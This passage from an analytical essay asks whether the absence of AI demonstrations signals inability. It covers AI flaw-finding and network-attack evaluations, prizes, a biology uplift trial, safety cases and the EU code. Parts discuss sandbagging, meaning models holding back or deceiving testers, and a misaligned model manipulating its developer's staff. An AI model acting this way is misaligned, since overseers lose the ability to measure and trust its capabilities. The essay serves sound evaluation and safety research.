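The unsolved problems offer evidence in both directions. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said that on some of them the systems had the right approach but didn't get every detail to work, a kind of failure that more attempts and checking can fix. On others they lacked one unexpected idea. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the published literature.

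The cost of getting a proof from the older model depends on its chance of success per attempt, which nobody knows. At $300 an attempt, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would need about 3,000 tries, or $900,000, for a 95% chance of at least one proof. Any large laboratory would have paid that for a famous conjecture. If the model succeeds once in 100,000 tries, the same chance would cost $90 million, which far fewer laboratories would have paid.

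Finding the one good proof among thousands of bad ones would also have been difficult. First Proof needed 30 specialists to judge at most 40 answers. Writing proofs in a language a computer can check avoids this problem, but older models were much worse at that too.

The evidence is thin, but the most likely explanation is that older models could have settled some lesser open problems earlier, while the major ones required better models. This also fits the budget experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, in which the oldest models didn't catch up even with extra computing.

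A laboratory could still give its models from 2024 and 2025 the local smoothing conjecture, with the newest scaffolds and a generous budget, to find out whether they can prove it. Their training data can't include the proof because it ended before October 2026. The test is possible only while laboratories keep the old models.

### The cases side by side

The table shows how long each silence lasted, counting from when people had the main ingredients or had begun a serious effort until the first convincing demonstration. Several of the starting points are debatable.

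| Case | Incentive to show it | Length of silence | Main cause | Did silence mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Small | 14 years and counting | Little serious effort, and perhaps real difficulty | Unknown |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Moderate, and trying was nearly free | 1.5 years | Few people had the idea | Yes, at least in part |
| Stratego | Small | 3 years | Few people tried, and methods were missing | Probably |
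| Protein structures | Large, though perhaps less for drug firms than it seemed | 1–2 years | Those who wanted it lacked the skills | Yes, briefly |
| Champion-level chess on a 486 | Large | At least 3 years | Nobody had invented the software | No, given the one-year limit |
| Driverless taxis | Enormous | 11 years | The cars weren't reliable enough | No |
| Major theorems | Large | About 3 years | The models weren't good enough | Mostly no |

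Weighing silence by incentives works fairly well in these cases. It gives the right answer for cars and most of the mathematics, and it rightly supports only weak conclusions for Stratego and Angry Birds. It goes wrong on chain-of-thought prompting and proteins, in both cases because far fewer capable people were trying than it seemed. Those two errors lasted at most two years, as we would expect if strong incentives eventually attract someone with the missing idea or skill, but two cases are very little evidence.

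### Overhangs that nobody has found

These cases are few, but a more serious weakness is that they can include a hidden ability only after someone has found it. We know that GPT-3 could reason better than its users thought because Wei and Kojima tried something new. If a model from 2021 had another ability that nobody ever looked for, it is recorded as something the model couldn't do.

This makes hidden abilities seem rarer than they are, and it also makes them seem to stay hidden for less time. Suppose 100 hidden abilities exist today and each has a 10% chance of being discovered in any year. After five years, people will have discovered about 41 of them. A historian who studies only those 41 will find that they stayed hidden for 2.8 years on average. The average for all 100 is ten years, because the other 59 each take more than five years to discover.

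Storytelling creates the opposite bias. An outsider who embarrasses an industry makes a good anecdote, so writers on AI retell AlphaFold's victory far more often than they mention the many tasks that people tried for years without success. Someone who learned the history from these anecdotes would think that silence is nearly always misleading. The table has the same bias, since most of its cases were included because they are famous.

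It is also a judgement to say that silence correctly indicated a capability was out of reach. For example, companies spent billions on driverless taxis without success, and Waymo needed years of further work. We infer from this that a driverless taxi was infeasible in 2014, but nobody has proved it.

A list like the one from 2016 avoids part of the problem, because the researchers chose its tasks before anyone knew how they would turn out. It therefore includes uninteresting failures and tasks nobody has tried, as well as successes. But it can't reveal an overhang that nobody has looked for, and as many as 19 of its 32 milestones may still lack a public demonstration. Some of those are beyond any laboratory, but others may need only a year of one team's work.

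## A worked case: AI and software flaws in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Almost all software contains flaws that nobody has noticed, and attackers can use the serious ones to crash a program or take over a computer. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

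Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations then rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

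The new model and the money arrived together, so the rise has two possible explanations. Mythos Preview may have been able to find flaws that earlier models couldn't. Or earlier models could have found them too, but nobody had paid for such a large search. In that case there was a capability overhang, and anyone who took the lack of mass discoveries before April as a sign of inability was wrong.

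### Stating the claims

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, which means building something that uses the flaw to do damage. A model may be good at one and bad at the other, so the question needs two claims:

> As of 1 March 2026, publicly available models can find 1,000 unknown flaws in widely used software within a year, for under $100 million, with outside experts confirming each flaw.

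> As of 1 March 2026, publicly available models can turn most serious flaws of this kind into working attacks without human help.

Mythos Preview exceeded the number in the claim about finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic ran it on 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. By 22 May, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and judged 1,726 to be real.

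Before April there were only smaller demonstrations. AISLE, a start-up, sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an article for the company, Fort counts more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025. They include all 12 flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. So AI could already find serious flaws in well-tested code, but nobody had shown that it could find thousands of them.

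### What the silence was worth in March

Suppose that on 1 March someone gave each claim a 50% chance of being true, a 25% chance of being true only of unreleased models, and a 25% chance of describing an ability that no existing model has. The formula for silence also uses the chance that someone would have demonstrated each ability by that date.

Few people had reason to pay for a bulk search for flaws. Someone who pays to search free software keeps very little of the benefit, because every user gets the repaired version for free. Anthropic said its search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. At that price, searching 281 projects would cost up to $5.6 million before anyone checked the results. Companies could search their own products and keep more of the benefit, but many of them would have to do it to find 1,000 flaws in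 total. A 0.3 chance that somebody tried on this scale seems reasonable. With a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.9 chance of publication, the chance of a demonstration is about 0.22.

Exploiting flaws is different, because laboratories and government institutes routinely test new models for it and publish many of the scores. The chance of an attempt might be 0.95, and the chance of a demonstration is 0.68. For unreleased models, the assumed figure is 0.1 in both cases.

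| | Starting probability | Finding in bulk, after silence | Exploiting, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models can do it | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| Only unreleased models can | 25% | 26% | 36% |
| No existing model can | 25% | 29% | 39% |

The lack of demonstrations was fair evidence that public models couldn't exploit most software flaws, but almost no evidence that they couldn't find flaws in bulk. Someone who treated a bulk search as an ordinary profitable task, with a 77% chance of being demonstrated if it were possible, would have lowered their probability that models could do it from 50% to 19%.

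### Older models and the same flaws

Soon after the announcement, three security companies tested older or smaller models on some of the flaws that Anthropic had made public. All three tests included the old flaw in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system.

Fort gave eight small or cheap models some background and the one function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight identified the whole problem, though another came close. Fort concludes that the surrounding system matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits from this conclusion, but Fort published the full transcripts and both the good and bad results.

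When a critic suggested testing the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models on it three times each, and 12 of the 18 runs still reported a flaw. The same models had reported a flaw in every run on the unrepaired code, so they were only 1.5 times as likely to report one when it was there. If one function in 100 had a serious flaw and the models performed this way on all of them, about 1.5% of their reports would be correct. They would probably give fewer false reports on ordinary code than on code that looks almost identical to a known flaw, but eight correct answers out of eight are much less impressive from models that report flaws so often.

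Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) came closer to Anthropic's conditions. The company gave five older models the whole file containing each flaw and asked each model to find the vulnerability, eight times for each flaw. None of the 80 runs produced a complete answer, and only three named the right function as the main problem and explained part of what was wrong with it. Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts described how the flaw worked.

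Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* got much better results from two of the same models. Its workflow had the model divide the file into parts, then assigned a separate agent to each part. The table compares the two models that both companies tested. "Partial" means the model picked the right function and explained some of the flaw.

| Test | Model | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
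|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, whole file | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8, plus 2 partial | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, one function | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 partial | 1 of 8, plus 7 partial |
| Semgrep, one function | GPT-5.4 | 8 partial | 8 partial |
| Vidoc Security, whole file in parts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vidoc Security, whole file in parts | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

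Opus 4.6 succeeded on the OpenBSD flaw in none of its eight tries in Semgrep's setup and in all three in Vidoc's. If the two setups had been equally good, the chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc's runs would have been 1 in 165. Semgrep also marked more strictly. On the FreeBSD flaw, no model earned full marks even when Semgrep showed it the right function, so some of the zeros in the table reflect the marking scheme. Sandbagging is unlikely, since laboratories sell this skill and only six of Semgrep's 80 whole-file runs ended in an empty answer or a refusal.

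Eight tries are also very few. A model that found the OpenBSD flaw once in 100 runs would have a 92% chance of missing it in all eight, but would almost certainly find it in a thousand runs on the right file. Anthropic's thousand runs covered all of OpenBSD, and the company has not said how many of them found this flaw.

Vidoc's results have limits too. The company sells security software, and it told the models which file to search. Neither model got more than part of the answer on two other flaws that Anthropic had published. Each file cost less than $30 to scan, so $20,000 would cover at least 660 files. Opus 4.6 might therefore have found the OpenBSD flaw for about what Anthropic spent, but only if something had first picked out the most promising files.

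### Curl and Firefox

Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Other AI scanners had been through the code first, so Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at this.

But a second search can only find what the first one missed. Suppose curl had 14 flaws that AI could find and the earlier tools had found 13. Mythos Preview could then find at most one, even if it would have found all 14 had it gone first. Curl is also one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and it does far less than a browser or an operating system, so there are fewer places where it could have a flaw.

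Firefox is the strongest case on the other side. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Mythos Preview found 271 of them. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. A browser company has strong reason to look for flaws in its own product, and older models had been on sale for months at prices Mozilla could afford. The lack of a similar result at Mozilla before April is therefore better evidence that the older models couldn't do this than the general lack of demonstrations was.

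The evidence still isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's announcement probably changed how hard people looked. A company that sees a 5% chance of a useful result may assign one engineer to search for flaws for a week. After reading that a model has found decades-old flaws in famous software, the same company may assign a whole team. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, reported doing the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks, but it credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's.

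### Epoch AI's split verdict

Epoch AI reached one conclusion about exploiting flaws and another about finding them. To measure exploitation, it combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released at about the same time, was two or three months ahead.

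The jump is hard to attribute to Glasswing's money, because benchmarks give each model the same tasks. The jump also helps explain why some people had seen no difference between the two models. They were often looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, or at benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum. Semgrep's *Mythos* also identifies exploiting flaws as the model's biggest advance.

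Epoch AI had no flaw-finding benchmark hard enough to separate the best models, so it had to rely on the count of recorded flaws. That count would rise if Mythos Preview were better at finding flaws, but also if people searched more. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better the model is on a fixed budget. It thinks the model's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. The two skills are connected, because a model that builds a working attack proves that the flaw is real.

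The rate of false alarms can decide whether a large search is practical. Suppose checking each report takes an expert half a day and costs $500. About 91% of the Mythos Preview reports that outsiders reviewed were real. At that rate, confirming 1,000 flaws takes about 1,100 reports, $550,000 and a little over two years of one person's time. If 2% of an older model's reports were real, confirming 1,000 flaws would take 50,000 reports, $25 million and 100 person-years. The older model would still satisfy the claim as worded, if someone could hire 100 qualified people. Anthropic was already short of reviewers with Mythos Preview, and more than 21,000 of its 23,019 candidates were still waiting for an outside check in late May.

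So "a new ability" and "somebody paid" overlap more than they seem to. A model that makes a search 45 times cheaper to check has changed what people can do, even if an older model could in principle have found every flaw on the list.

### Old and new models on equal budgets

AISI compared older and newer models on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with the same limit of 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

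Three finishes against none could easily be luck, since two equally good models would produce a gap this large in Mythos Preview's favour about one time in ten. But *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model finished six times, and two equally good models would produce six against none only about once in 185 times. It also reports that GPT-5.5 finished three times, so within weeks Anthropic's model wasn't the only one that could do it.

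The same number of tokens costs more with some models than with others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, and Mythos Preview cost several times as much per token, so a fairer test for a buyer would have given Opus 4.6 several runs for each run of the newer model. The Last Ones also contains deliberately planted weaknesses, so it measures skill in attacking a network much more than finding unknown flaws in code. On that skill, the evidence agrees with Epoch AI's benchmarks. AISI counts the April jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen since it began testing.

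A clearer contrast came at the end of the year. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take it over, while two later OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

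| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78%, by the same arithmetic as for runs of failures. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The network had not changed, and a burst of spending is a poor explanation for the result, because the successful runs cost a few hundred dollars, which would hardly have stopped anyone from trying with the older model.

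Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. All three make the result a poor guide to what a member of the public could do to a real company. They matter less for the comparison between models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages.

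The security company Irregular also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. The differences were larger in its other tests, but even GPT-6 Astra didn't successfully attack a fully hardened target. None of these comparisons used an older model to repeat Anthropic's search of 281 projects, so they are much better evidence about attacking than about finding flaws in bulk.

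### Which inputs hindsight corrects

The March estimates gave a 25% chance that no existing model could either find flaws in bulk or exploit most of them. Mythos Preview did both, which rules out that possibility. Removing it leaves a 64% chance that public models could already find flaws in bulk and a 41% chance that they could exploit most of them.

The later evidence greatly lowers the estimate for exploiting flaws. If the benchmark jump was ten times as likely with a new ability as without one, that estimate falls from 41% to about 7%. For finding flaws, the results of the tests by AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc roughly cancel out. The timing is slight evidence against the older models, since a rise that depended only on money could have come in any month. If the timing was twice as likely with a new ability as without one, the estimate for finding flaws falls from 64% to 47%. So the ability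 to exploit most flaws was very probably new in April. The ability to find them in bulk may or may not have been new, but the older models would have needed far more human checking.

Hindsight also shows that the estimated chance of a demonstration in March was too high for bulk finding. Semgrep's setup looked reasonable but failed with a model that did well in Vidoc's, so a try was less likely to succeed than the 0.8 suggests. Publication was also slower than assumed. By 22 May the 23,019 candidates had led to only 97 repairs and 88 published warnings, so a similar search that began in January might have had no public results by 1 March. If the chances of success and of publication in time were both 0.5, the chance of a demonstration drops from 0.22 to under 0.08, and the absence of one would have lowered the 50% only to 49%.

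The 0.3 chance that somebody would try is harder to correct. Anthropic paid for a huge search, but only once it had a model it believed in, so its search is weak evidence of whether anyone would have paid for one with Opus 4.6. Criminals and intelligence agencies may have run such a search with older models and kept the flaws secret. No one has published a test of an older model on the same projects, as they stood in March, with the same budget and reviewers.

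## Paying for a test that can settle the question

Someone could still test older models on Anthropic's 281 projects. That might cost several million dollars, and it would mostly settle an argument about the past. A test is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision and the expected gain from deciding better is larger than the cost.

### What a result is worth

Suppose an insurer is about to sign a three-year contract with a firm whose staff will process its claims, but could instead build a system around an AI model. If current models can do the job, the system would save $4 million compared with the contract. If they can't, the insurer would lose $2 million. Nobody has demonstrated the ability, and the insurer puts the chance that models have it at 25%. Building the system would lose $500,000 on average, so the insurer plans to sign. It would build the system only if the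 chance were above one in three.

A testing company offers a trial on old claims. If models can do the job, the trial has an 80% chance of showing it. If they can't, there is a 5% chance of a false success. The insurer therefore has a 20% chance of a true success, which saves $4 million, and a 3.75% chance of a false one, which costs $2 million. If the models fail the trial, the insurer signs the contract as it would have anyway. On average the trial is worth $725,000 to the insurer, far more than its $50,000 price.

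The same trial would be worthless to an insurer that started at 90%. The insurer already plans to build the system, and a failed trial would lower its estimate only to about 65%, still well above one in three. A trial could change the insurer's decision only if it had about a 95% chance of detecting the ability.

The value of a trial depends heavily on the quality of the test. If a poor setup gives the testers only a 30% chance of detecting the ability, the trial is worth $225,000 to the first insurer. Better elicitation would add $500,000 to that, so the insurer should be willing to pay for a few more weeks of work on the prompts and the scaffold.

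If ten insurers face the same choice, the result is worth $7.25 million to them together, but each would prefer that another insurer pay for the test. Arrow described this problem for inventions that are easy to copy, and it is a reason for an industry group, a charity or a government to pay instead.

### Three prizes

The sponsor of a prize pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who is likely to succeed. The winner earns something even if everybody copies the method afterwards, but the entrants bear the cost of all the failures.

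In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. He later opened the contest to all nationalities, and in 1973 he raised the prize to £50,000. Teams had managed straight flights since 1961, but their aircraft were delicate and took a long time to repair after a crash. Paul MacCready, an American engineer, owed about $100,000 after guaranteeing a loan for a business that failed. He noticed that the prize would cover most of the debt. He built a huge, slow aircraft out of aluminium tubes, wire and plastic film, which his team could mend quickly and redesign. The aircraft won the prize in August 1977, about a year after he started.

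MacCready's materials had been on sale for years, so the flight was probably feasible long before anyone made it. The prize went unclaimed for 18 years partly because it was small for most of that time and partly because nobody had thought of building an aircraft that was cheap to repair after a crash.

The Vesuvius Challenge got a result much faster. Its goal was to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal in AD 79 and that are too brittle to unroll. The computer scientist Brent Seales had worked for about 20 years on reading such scrolls from X-ray scans. In March 2023 he and two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, offered $700,000 to anyone who could read four passages of at least 140 characters each by the end of the year.

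The organisers also gave smaller prizes for progress and had the winners publish their methods so that other entrants could build on them. Luke Farritor, a student, won $40,000 for finding the first ten letters. He then joined two other entrants, Youssef Nader and Julian Schilliger, and the three won the main prize with more than 2,000 characters of Greek. The organisers spent over $1 million on prizes in all.

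The third case is the ARC Prize, a contest to solve visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. In 2025 the contest used a set called ARC-AGI-2 and offered a grand prize of $700,000 for solving 85% of its hidden puzzles. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. The best entry solved 24% for $0.20 per puzzle, and nobody won the grand prize.

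### What an unclaimed prize shows

The 2025 result doesn't show that AI couldn't solve these puzzles, even though the contest drew so many entries. The contest limited how much computing an entry could use and required it to run offline, so entrants couldn't use the leading commercial models. IntuitionLabs reports that ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for a system by the company Poetiq on 5 December 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% in March 2026. Those scores come from a different set of hidden puzzles, but the gap between them and the contest result is far too large to be explained by the change of puzzles.

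The unclaimed prize was better evidence about small systems that run offline, but it didn't show that the task was infeasible even for them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the next year's contest, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Since "feasible" allows a year of work by a rich laboratory, 85% was probably feasible, or very close to it, when the 2025 prize went unclaimed.

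The number of entrants is weak evidence of how hard each one tried. If one of the 1,455 teams had been certain to win the $700,000 prize, and all had been equally likely to, each team's expected winnings would have been about $480. That could have justified a weekend of work for someone interested only in the money. Many entrants surely cared more about the puzzle or their reputation, and strong teams had better odds. But a leading laboratory could earn far more by putting the same engineers on a product, so the prize was unlikely to attract one.

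For an unclaimed prize, the chance that somebody would have won if the task were feasible depends on the following:

- whether the people most able to do it could enter, and wanted to
- how the prize compares with the cost of a serious attempt, after allowing for the chance that a rival wins
- how long the contest has been open to systems as good as today's
- whether the rules forbid something that a real user would be free to do.

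Someone might have given the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest a 40% chance of producing a winner if a score of 85% was feasible within the contest's limits. If they had also thought there was a 50% chance that it was feasible, the lack of a winner would lower that estimate to about 38%. The contest hardly tested the claim that no AI system at all could reach 85%.

Winning a prize also doesn't always show that a system met the target. ARC-AGI-2 was due to retire after 2026, and the grand prize would go to that year's top score under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, so an entry could have won without reaching 85%. The evidence that Chen's system met the target is therefore its score.

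### A trial with 153 beginners

A prize is no use for learning how much AI helps an ordinary person, because only the best entrant counts. It would also be a bad way to study a dangerous skill, since the sponsor would be paying people to develop it. A funded trial costs the same whether the AI succeeds or fails, and the researchers control who takes part and how hard they try.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on the kind of tasks that worry biosecurity experts. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the work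 didn't know which group it came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With a 5% chance of a false positive, the lack of a significant difference lowers the probability that AI doubled the odds from 50% to about 40%, and the probability that it tripled them from 50% to about 22%. With the 90% chance of detection that the trial's planners wanted, the probability would have fallen to about 10%.

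In addition to the trial's main outcome, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. Still, it suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help at most.

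METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), so money wasn't the main obstacle. It was harder to find people who could run such a study, and four of them had to work on it for over a year.

Even a weak trial can be worth its price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government sees a 5% chance that a model gives dangerous help, and that such help would cause $1 billion of expected harm unless the government spent $100 million on safeguards. Without a test, it wouldn't buy the safeguards, because they cost more than the $50 million of harm it expects. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting the danger, and no false alarms, would be worth about $16 million, or eight times its price.

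Some evidence suggests that the real trial changed people's minds. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after respondents saw the result and each other's forecasts. But the trial was worth its cost only if it led somebody to choose different safeguards or spend money differently.

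| Case | What the sponsor paid | Who tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer prize | £50,000, on success | Amateur and university teams | Won 18 years after the first offer |
| Vesuvius Challenge | Over $1 million, on success and for progress | Anyone, with shared methods | Won within a year |
| ARC Prize, on ARC-AGI-2 | $700,000 for the grand prize in 2025 | 1,455 teams in 2025 | Unclaimed in 2025; four teams passed the target in 2026 |
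| Biology trial | $1.9 million, whatever the result | 153 beginners | No significant difference |

A prize is a good way to find out whether anybody can do something once, especially if outsiders may have ideas the sponsor lacks. A trial is usually better if the sponsor needs to learn something from a failure.

### Designing a test whose failure means something

The testers should use the strongest model they can get. If the question is about AI in general and last year's model fails, someone will probably have to repeat the test with a newer one. Where possible, the testers should also run an older model under the same conditions to find out whether new models make a difference. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a program, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.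 Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

They should also decide in advance how much money and effort to spend on elicitation, and report both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model a score of 62.7% on a newer set of puzzles, in a run that used the foundation's standard setup and cost $26,000. With a different setup, called a Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). A report that gave only the first score would lead readers to think that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond the model.

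Somebody has to check that the task can be done at all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public working independently. The Vesuvius organisers had loose fragments of papyrus with visible ink, so entrants could check that their methods found real letters. For a problem that nobody has solved, testers can run the whole procedure on a similar problem with a known answer. If the grader doesn't accept the model's correct answer there, a failure on the real problem is no evidence that the model can't solve it.

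It also helps to know how often people succeed without AI. In the biology trial, five people without AI completed the core tasks, so the tasks were possible, but so few succeeded that any improvement was hard to detect. A larger pilot might have revealed the low success rate before the researchers spent most of the money.

A stopping rule keeps testers who expect a failure from giving up after a few bad runs, and testers who want a success from continuing until they get a lucky one. The number of runs should depend on the lowest success rate that would matter. If that rate is 1%, the test needs about 300 independent runs by the rule of three. Work on the setup needs a limit too. For example, testers might stop after three changes in a row fail to improve the score on practice tasks.

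The testers should commit to publishing the result either way, and the sponsor should pay them the same amount for a failure as for a success. If the plan is public and includes a deadline, readers will notice when no report appears. If the skill is dangerous, the testers can publish the outcome and give the methods only to people who need them.

Finally, a failure should count as evidence about current models only until a set date. Developers released four new frontier models while the biology trial was running. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They think a new trial could find a larger effect. METR suggests running a new trial about every six months, with cheaper benchmarks in between. Repeats should cost less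 because much of the work in the first trial was setup.

The insurer's plan might look like this:

> The testers will give the two strongest public models 200 old claims, with the software and documents that a clerk would have. Two clerks will process the same claims first, and the testers will replace any claim that neither clerk gets right. The testers may spend up to $30,000 and six weeks improving the setup on 100 other claims, and will stop sooner if three changes in a row bring no gain. A model passes if it handles at least 190 of the 200 claims correctly. The testers will publish the result by 1 June 2027, whether or not a model passes. A failure stops counting on 1 December 2027, or earlier if a clearly stronger model appears.

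### Arguing that a model can't do harm

Failed tests matter more when AI developers use them to argue that a model is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a particular system in a particular setting won't create an unacceptable risk. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes three kinds of argument that can support a safety case. An inability argument is that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even if it tried. The other two are that safeguards would stop the model, and that it can be trusted not to try.

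Dassanayake and colleagues apply this to a model that might manipulate its developer's staff. The developer would test how well the model manipulates people, after working hard to bring out its best performance. The developer could argue that the model is unable to manipulate staff if it consistently failed the test, or if it lacked a skill that manipulation requires, such as planning or understanding what other people believe. As models improve, this argument will stop working for more and more kinds of harm, and developers will have to rely on the other two arguments.

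An inability argument needs more than a failed test, because someone misusing the model could try harder than the testers did. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a way to address this. The developer first chooses a measure of the harm, such as the number of security holes the model plants in a company's software each month. It then builds a safe task of similar difficulty, finds the best performance anyone can get from the model on it, and uses that result to estimate an upper limit on the real harm.

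In the third step, the developer assembles a team of testers at least as capable as the people it fears. If the worry is a terrorist working alone, Redwood Research suggests that 100 full-time contractors would be more capable, since they would outnumber the likely terrorists and probably have more skill. If this team can't get the model to do the task, a lone terrorist with the same model and the same published methods probably can't either. The argument depends on comparing skill and labour, which is much easier than directly estimating what a model can do. It is far less reassuring about a government that can employ thousands of specialists.

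The model may need a stand-in too, in case it holds back during the test. The developer can retrain a copy to do its best on the dangerous task and assume that the original could do equally well. Redwood Research warns that this may fail for ordinary reasons. For instance, a model trained to imitate people may do worse than it would with its own strategy that no person would think of.

### When anyone can download the model

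This limit holds only for the methods that exist when the developer runs the test. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods improve, and tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model if the result gets worse.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy for good and spend years retraining the model or building better tools around it. The stand-in team would then have to match everything that the world's AI researchers will come up with, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble one that could. The developer instead has to forecast future improvements and leave a large margin for error.

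Suppose there is a 10% chance in any six months that new methods will make a model dangerous. A developer that keeps the weights private and tests twice a year faces that risk for at most six months before it can respond. If it had published the weights, the model would have about a 47% chance of becoming dangerous within three years, and nobody could take the weights back. METR similarly says that its proposal for trials every six months works only if a developer can still change course after seeing the result.

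### What the EU's code requires

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into rules. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how they can meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is optional, and developers may show that they comply with the law in other ways. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the timetable allowed the European Commission to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

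The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under its Appendix 3.2, developers who sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise the risk that the tests fail to draw out what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging. The methods mentioned in the appendix include more computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

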